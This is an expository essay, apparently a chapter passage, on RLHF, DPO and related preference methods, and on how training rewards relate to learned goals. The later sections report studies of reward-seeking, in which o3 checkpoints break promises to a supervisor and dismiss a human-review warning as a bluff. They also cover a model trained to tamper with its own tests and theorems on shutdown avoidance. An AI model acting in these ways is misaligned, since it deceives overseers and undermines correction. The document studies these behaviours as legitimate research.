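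The missing constant does not matter here, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. A constant gave the delivery robot a reason to prolong its work, but the assistant gives exactly one answer to each prompt, so it receives the constant once, whichever answer it gives. The term "implicit reward" names the formula and does not imply that the trained model has a corresponding goal.

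The proof assumes that people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, that the data cover the relevant answers, and that training finds the exact optimum.

### When comparisons do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

Training through a reward model and training directly with DPO can have the same optimum even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that they do whenever some reward function fits the comparisons best. Each reward function fits the comparisons as well as its optimal policy does under DPO, so a policy that fit better would yield a reward function that also fit better, contradicting the assumption. However, if the Bradley–Terry model is false, the shared optimum may misrepresent what people prefer.

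If everyone prefers one answer to another, no reward function fits best, because widening the reward gap always improves the fit. DPO then pushes the probability of the losing answer to zero, however large β is. Small samples make this likely. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, in which case DPO will treat the preference as certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested a case with three answers in which each pair was compared once and the results formed a consistent ranking. For every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving the top answer.

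"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF is more robust than DPO because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from a fixed policy, minus the KL penalty. This probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and everyone prefers the first. IPO gives the first answer a probability of 73% with β = 0.5 and 52% with β = 5, whereas DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

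### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Even a network with billions of weights can represent only a small fraction of all policies, because there are far more combinations of prompts and answers than weights. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example in which this limit makes DPO fail. Answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of ⅓. The model has a single weight θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make A more likely without making B less likely.

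Suppose unlimited comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but almost all of them are between A and C. With β = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1 to match the reward gap between A and C. The probabilities of A, B and C become 67%, 9% and 24%. B, the best answer, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ close to −1, which gives B a probability of 66% and raises the average reward to 2.42. If most comparisons were between A and B, DPO would favour B too.

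As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to each implicit reward. The term may vary only in ways that would not change the RLHF policy, so training can fit the comparisons without distorting the policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Its accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The theory predicts this improvement, although the extra terms may also have helped in other ways.

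The reward model can be too small as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which route is better in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Network can represent the optimal policy | Network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO at least as good | Either may be better |

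If both networks are too small in exactly the same way, the two routes are again equal. Shi and colleagues tested the cases with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large, treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they instead froze most of the reward model. These experiments used online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's own answers during training.

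### When the data leave out some answers

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of ⅓ each, but labellers compare only A with B, and each wins half the time. DPO's measure of fit depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so any policy that makes the two equally likely is optimal, including one that gives C a probability of 98%. When Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran DPO on such data, the reference policy had no effect on the resulting policy at any β.

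The comparisons do not determine C's reward in RLHF either, but the KL penalty limits the effect of a wrong estimate. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of C stays between 16% and 58%.

DPO can fail even when the reference policy covers every answer, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where that policy gives all three answers the same probability.

### Why the routes differ in practice

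In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the equivalence for the case where the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. They then tried to reproduce it experimentally, using Pythia language models to summarise text. The reward model and the policy started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons. The direct route was ordinary DPO. For the reward-model route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst.

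With GPT-4o judging the summaries, training through a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than training directly. The gap stayed about the same with different amounts of data. This is puzzling because the reward model contains only information already in the comparisons, and the new summaries came with no new human judgements.

DPO did worse partly because it had not reached the optimum. When Swamy and colleagues trained a DPO policy further with the reward model, its score improved on the objective that both routes are supposed to optimise. But more training of the same kind did not remove the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the reward-model route barely improved its results, which counts against the idea that additional samples make optimisation easier.

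Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score complete answers. A policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has to take into account how the answer is likely to continue. Shi and colleagues give the exact formula. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp(q/β). For the last token, q is the reward of the answer. For earlier tokens,

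q = β log E[exp(q′/β)],

where q′ is the value for the next token and the average is over the reference policy's choices of that token.

Suppose β = 1, a good answer has reward 1, and a bad answer has reward 0. If the reference policy produces a good answer half the time after a certain opening word, q for that word is log(0.5e + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. If it does so only 10% of the time, q is about 0.16. The reward model is the same in both cases, but DPO has to learn a different value for the opening word.

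The translation is thus exact in both directions, but going from a reward to its best policy is much harder. That takes reinforcement learning, while computing a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all the policies the network can represent.

This explanation predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, where there is little to plan, the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. It brought no improvement when they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the words it shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and a writer who knew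 it could simply copy it. Both tests also changed other things, including who supplied the preferences, but they show that sampling new answers does not help by itself.

Shi and colleagues prove that the difference in difficulty can be large. In a task they constructed, answers have two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, but DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, d/n is about three times k log d / n, ignoring constants. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models also learned more than DPO from small data sets.

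### Group preferences that run in a cycle

Comparisons usually come from many people, and a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose Ines, Karl and a nurse each rank three answers from best to worst. Ines ranks them brief, detailed, cautious. Karl ranks them detailed, cautious, brief, and the nurse ranks them cautious, brief, detailed. Two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to brief. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, and no reward function can reproduce them, because the brief answer would need a higher reward than itself.

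*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains the sizes of the majorities. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then about 69% must prefer A to C.

RLHF and DPO still produce a policy from cyclic preferences, but the policy depends on how often the labellers compared each pair. If they compared each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, and the policy stays the same as the reference policy. The brief answer gets the highest reward if most comparisons were between brief and detailed, and the detailed answer does if most were between detailed and cautious.

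If three labellers rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, even if some answers tend to rank higher than others. In their model, the probability that a majority prefers one answer to each of the others tends to zero, and with three labellers it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. A good answer that won in this way would make a cycle among poor answers mostly harmless. The model draws each labeller's ranking independently and limits how much more popular one answer can be than another. Labellers who check answers to a factual question probably agree much more than the model assumes.

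#### Training as a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, uses no reward function. Developers fit a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Two language models then play a game in which the winner is the one whose answer people prefer. In the clinic's cycle, a model that always gives the brief answer loses two times in three to a model that always gives the cautious one. At equilibrium, a model gives each answer a third of the time, and no other policy can beat it in more than half of the comparisons.

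Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats each of the others by majority. RLHF without the penalty tends to settle on one answer, which ignores everyone who prefers a different one. A mixture gives minorities some weight, but two patients with the same question may then get different advice.

IPO is an intermediate case that optimises preference probabilities against a fixed policy, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). Each answer's reward is its win rate against that policy, so IPO still ranks all answers on one scale, but the ranking can change if the fixed policy does. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for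 Nash learning.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods aim at what people prefer, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue is the wrong target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A preference between two answers leaves out the reasons behind it, and a single number hides that some values may not be comparable, as with Ines's choice between a robot and a training course. They also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For example, a patient with a cold might prefer to hear that antibiotics will help, but a good clinic assistant would not say so.

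A defender of preferences as the target could reply that part of this criticism calls for better models of people. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) still try to infer a person's preferences, but they replace the usual assumption that the person already acts almost optimally with the assumption that the person is still learning what to do. They prove that an algorithm can infer the reward function with guaranteed accuracy for some models of the learner, and that no such guarantee is possible for others. This work deals with people's mistakes but does not address whether an AI system should satisfy the preferences it infers.

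A defender could also reply that RLHF and DPO work mathematically for any comparisons, so the clinic could ask labellers which answer better meets the standards for a medical assistant, instead of which one they like. But a defender who says this concedes much of the criticism, because the standards are then the target and the comparisons are only evidence about them. The technical problem also remains, because if labellers disagree about what the standards require, their judgements can form a cycle just as their preferences can.

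## From the training reward to the goals of the trained model

Developers use a reward, derived from human comparisons or from a program that checks answers, to change a policy. People often describe the trained model as an agent with this reward as its utility function. That description is accurate for an optimal policy in its training environments. But other reward functions make the same policy optimal there, and arguments about safety usually depend on what the model will do in other environments.

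### Optimised for a reward, or pursuing it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analysed what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, argued in an essay the same year that such a model's goal can differ from its reward. A system optimised for an objective may have a different goal or none at all. Manufacturers have optimised bottle caps, but a bottle cap has no goal. Natural selection optimised humans for reproduction, yet few people try to donate as many eggs or as much sperm as they can.

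Mikulik imagined an agent that earns its reward by reaching the exit door of a maze. The doors are always red in training, but in the test mazes they are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the doors, blunder into walls, or competently head for the red objects. The training reward is the same in all three cases. Standard algorithms use the reward only to adjust the policy between actions, and the policy has no access to it when choosing an action. Mikulik argued that, at best, the policy has learned an accurate representation of the reward, which good performance in training does not guarantee.

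Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is usually a mistake to think of reward as a goal at all. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, taking action a in situation s changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = ηG ∇log π(a|s),

where η is a small step size and G is the return that followed. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so a high return strengthens whatever computation produced the action. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but if it has never pressed the button itself, no return has ever reinforced pressing it.

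The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy do not close this gap, because they require the agent to try every action in every state, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a door, and the doors are the only red objects, then training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching doors.

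Turner assumed that a policy has no concept of reward early in training, so there would be no reasoning about reward to reinforce. As he later acknowledged, this part of his argument has become less convincing, because a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will pursue reward directly, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce this spontaneously.

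### Goal misgeneralisation

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the failure that Mikulik had imagined. They used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and rewarded agents for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right, often past the coin. The reward function was correct, but during training an agent could earn the reward either by seeking the coin or by going right.

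Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent meets the training objective on the training distributions but pursues a different goal on new ones while keeping its capabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it formally. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a version in language models. The models were trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and they learned to choose by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this shift, but unevenly.

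A larger experiment shows that the reward function alone does not determine what an agent learns to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents learned one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

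The agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and goals learned in the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. Two agents trained on the same two reward functions can therefore end up with different goals. Any rule that translates rewards into learned goals needs the training history as an input, and probably the network's built-in biases too.

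Levine writes that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Brown and Young propose such a theory for the agents in their mazes. It describes an agent with a few numbers, such as how much the agent values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. The theory predicts the agents' choices well, but nobody has shown that a similarly small set of numbers would work for a language model.

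### Why a capable model might pursue its reward

The opposing argument starts from the same fact about reinforcement. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training increases the influence of any pattern of computation whose actions lead to more reward. If a grader has flaws, a model that aims at the grader's approval scores higher than one that aims at what the developers intended. The approval-seeking model also has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where no specific habit applies but it can work out what will earn reward.

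Other motivations fit training equally well. A model with an unrelated long-term goal might seek reward so that training leaves that goal intact, which AI safety researchers call scheming. A collection of narrower motivations might also produce the best behaviour on every training task. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's reflection might change its motivations.

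Even "pursuing reward" is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes seeking reward over the current episode, seeking the return that reinforces the current action, and seeking influence over how the deployed model behaves. The first two lead to identical behaviour when a language model receives a single undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, but to different behaviour when different actions in the episode receive different returns. A model that seeks influence might give up reward in a test if a high score would lead its developers to retrain it.

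*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking takes over. Suppose a model reasons about its reward in a fraction p of its attempts. These attempts earn s_R on average and the others earn s_L, so the expected reward is

p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L.

If training adjusts the log-odds of p and of s_L by gradient ascent on this expression, the log-odds of p rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L), and those of s_L at a rate proportional to (1 − p)s_L(1 − s_L). With p = 0.001, s_R = 0.8 and s_L = 0.5, the two rates are about 0.0003 and 0.25. The ordinary skill improves so much faster that reasoning about reward soon loses its advantage.

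Suppose the model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while the ordinary skills do not transfer at all. The first rate becomes about 0.3, and reward-seeking can win. The post calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real training run. But the post identifies three quantities to measure: how often a model reasons about reward at the start, how much this reasoning helps, and how well it transfers.

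### Experiments on reward-seeking

A model that pursues its reward and one that pursues the developers' intentions behave identically whenever the reward and the intentions agree. To tell the two models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies adopt the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is sensitive to the grader rather than to the users.

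The swap matters because a model might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. To check the method, the researchers first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests that compared the grader with users.

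They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Their tendency to side with users over leadership, or with either of them over a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

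| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards task completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that tampers with the tests that check its code. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader changed how often the original model chose one coding style by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the cheating model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

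These results are good evidence that trained models sometimes act on beliefs about reward, but they do not establish that reward is the models' final goal. Turner's test is stricter. After ordinary training, a model must reliably choose reward over completing the task when it can't have both, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise test, the late checkpoint breaks its promise to complete the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly found that models often learn to exploit loopholes in four training games without being instructed to, but a model can learn to exploit a rewarded loophole without any general interest in reward.

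Højmark and colleagues' measure also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard it is to tell these apart in practice. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and a tag hints that the other kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, sometimes even when the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning. It often reasoned that the warning was a bluff, as a model with either motive might. The released version of o3, which had gone through safety training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

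The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have had side effects, but these are less likely to explain why the late checkpoint responded so much more strongly than the early one to the same documents.

### Power-seeking in trained agents

Turner's earlier theorem, that most reward functions favour keeping options open, is about optimal policies. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a process is retargetable if changing its goal parameters can redirect its choice from a smaller set of options to a larger one. The process can be a maximiser, an agent that settles for a good enough option, or a training run.

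The robot in the earlier example can turn left into a storeroom or right towards two offices. Suppose a designer assigns different rewards to the three rooms, and training sends the robot to the side with the best room in only 70% of runs. Swapping the storeroom's reward with an office's can still change which way the robot usually goes, so the robot is more likely to go right under two thirds of the reward assignments, the same share as for a perfect optimiser. But if we choose an assignment at random, the robot goes right in only ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.7, or about 57%, of runs.

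If the robot never explores the right-hand side during training, it goes left whatever the rewards are, and the theorem doesn't apply. A network's biases could also break the symmetry. Some shapes were more salient than others to Brown and Young's agents, so swapping the rewards of two objects might not swap how the agent behaves towards them. Like the earlier theorem, this one counts all the rewards a designer could have chosen.

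Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) asked instead what an agent will do in a new situation after training on one particular reward. They assumed that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, drawn at random from all those compatible with the training rewards. Under these and some further simplifying assumptions, they proved that an agent that can choose whether to shut down is likely to avoid shutdown.

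The argument relies on training leaving some rewards undetermined. Suppose the clinic's robot has never encountered shutdown or any of four new wings, and must now either switch itself off or settle in one of the wings. Training has not determined the rewards of these five outcomes, so every relabelling of the outcomes is equally compatible with the training. Shutdown has the highest reward in one fifth of the relabellings, and the robot avoids it in the other four fifths.

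The weakest assumption is that the learned goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with training. In CoinRun, both "get the coin" and "go right" were compatible with training, but the agents did not learn them equally often. Brown and Young's results suggest that learned goals follow the salient features of earlier goals. If developers include shutdown in training, that also constrains the value the agent assigns to it. The theorem gives a reason to expect power-seeking when we know nothing about how a network generalises, and evidence about generalisation can strengthen or weaken that expectation.

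### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

Researchers can also ignore the training reward and infer a goal from the finished model's choices. Brown and Young did this with the Bradley–Terry model, giving each object a score in place of a reward. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs of objects and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Shah's construction gives a utility function for any behaviour, but the Bradley–Terry model could have failed, because 24 scores had to account for 276 comparisons. The success is surprising because the agents had trained with only one goal object per maze, so they had never had to choose between two.

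Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, using a set of several hundred short descriptions. They gave every outcome x a utility with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted the model

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

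The measures of coherence correspond to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Larger models gave more decisive answers and had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin toss. The utilities also fitted larger models' choices better, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o placed unequal values on lives from different countries, and some models valued their own existence or wellbeing above that of some humans.

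Part of this coherence comes from the format of the questions. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time and is scored as indifferent. A model that cannot compare the outcomes could get the same score.

Later work found that the answers depend heavily on wording. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that language models' apparent cultural values changed with the way questions were presented. When they allowed a model to answer that it valued lives from different countries equally, the unequal valuation largely disappeared. Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han compared the general principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found that a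 minor change in prompt format could often reverse a choice.

A model's stated preferences also only partly predict its actions. In Mazeika and colleagues' test with open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are several options, but it leaves many choices unexplained. The late o3 checkpoint gave its promise and then broke it in 87% or 9% of cases, depending on its beliefs about the grader. A utility function fitted to its stated preferences about honesty would have to include those beliefs to predict what it did.

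A good fit on held-out pairs therefore justifies predicting further choices of the same kind, in the same format. If the fit also holds when the questions are reworded, when the model can abstain, and when it performs real tasks with tools, the prediction extends to those conditions. The fit does not show that the model computes utilities internally, or that its preferences came from its training reward rather than from the human writing it learned to imitate. A clinic that wants to know whether its assistant would falsify a record to avoid shutdown would learn more from testing it in realistic versions of that situation than from asking it to rank the outcomes.
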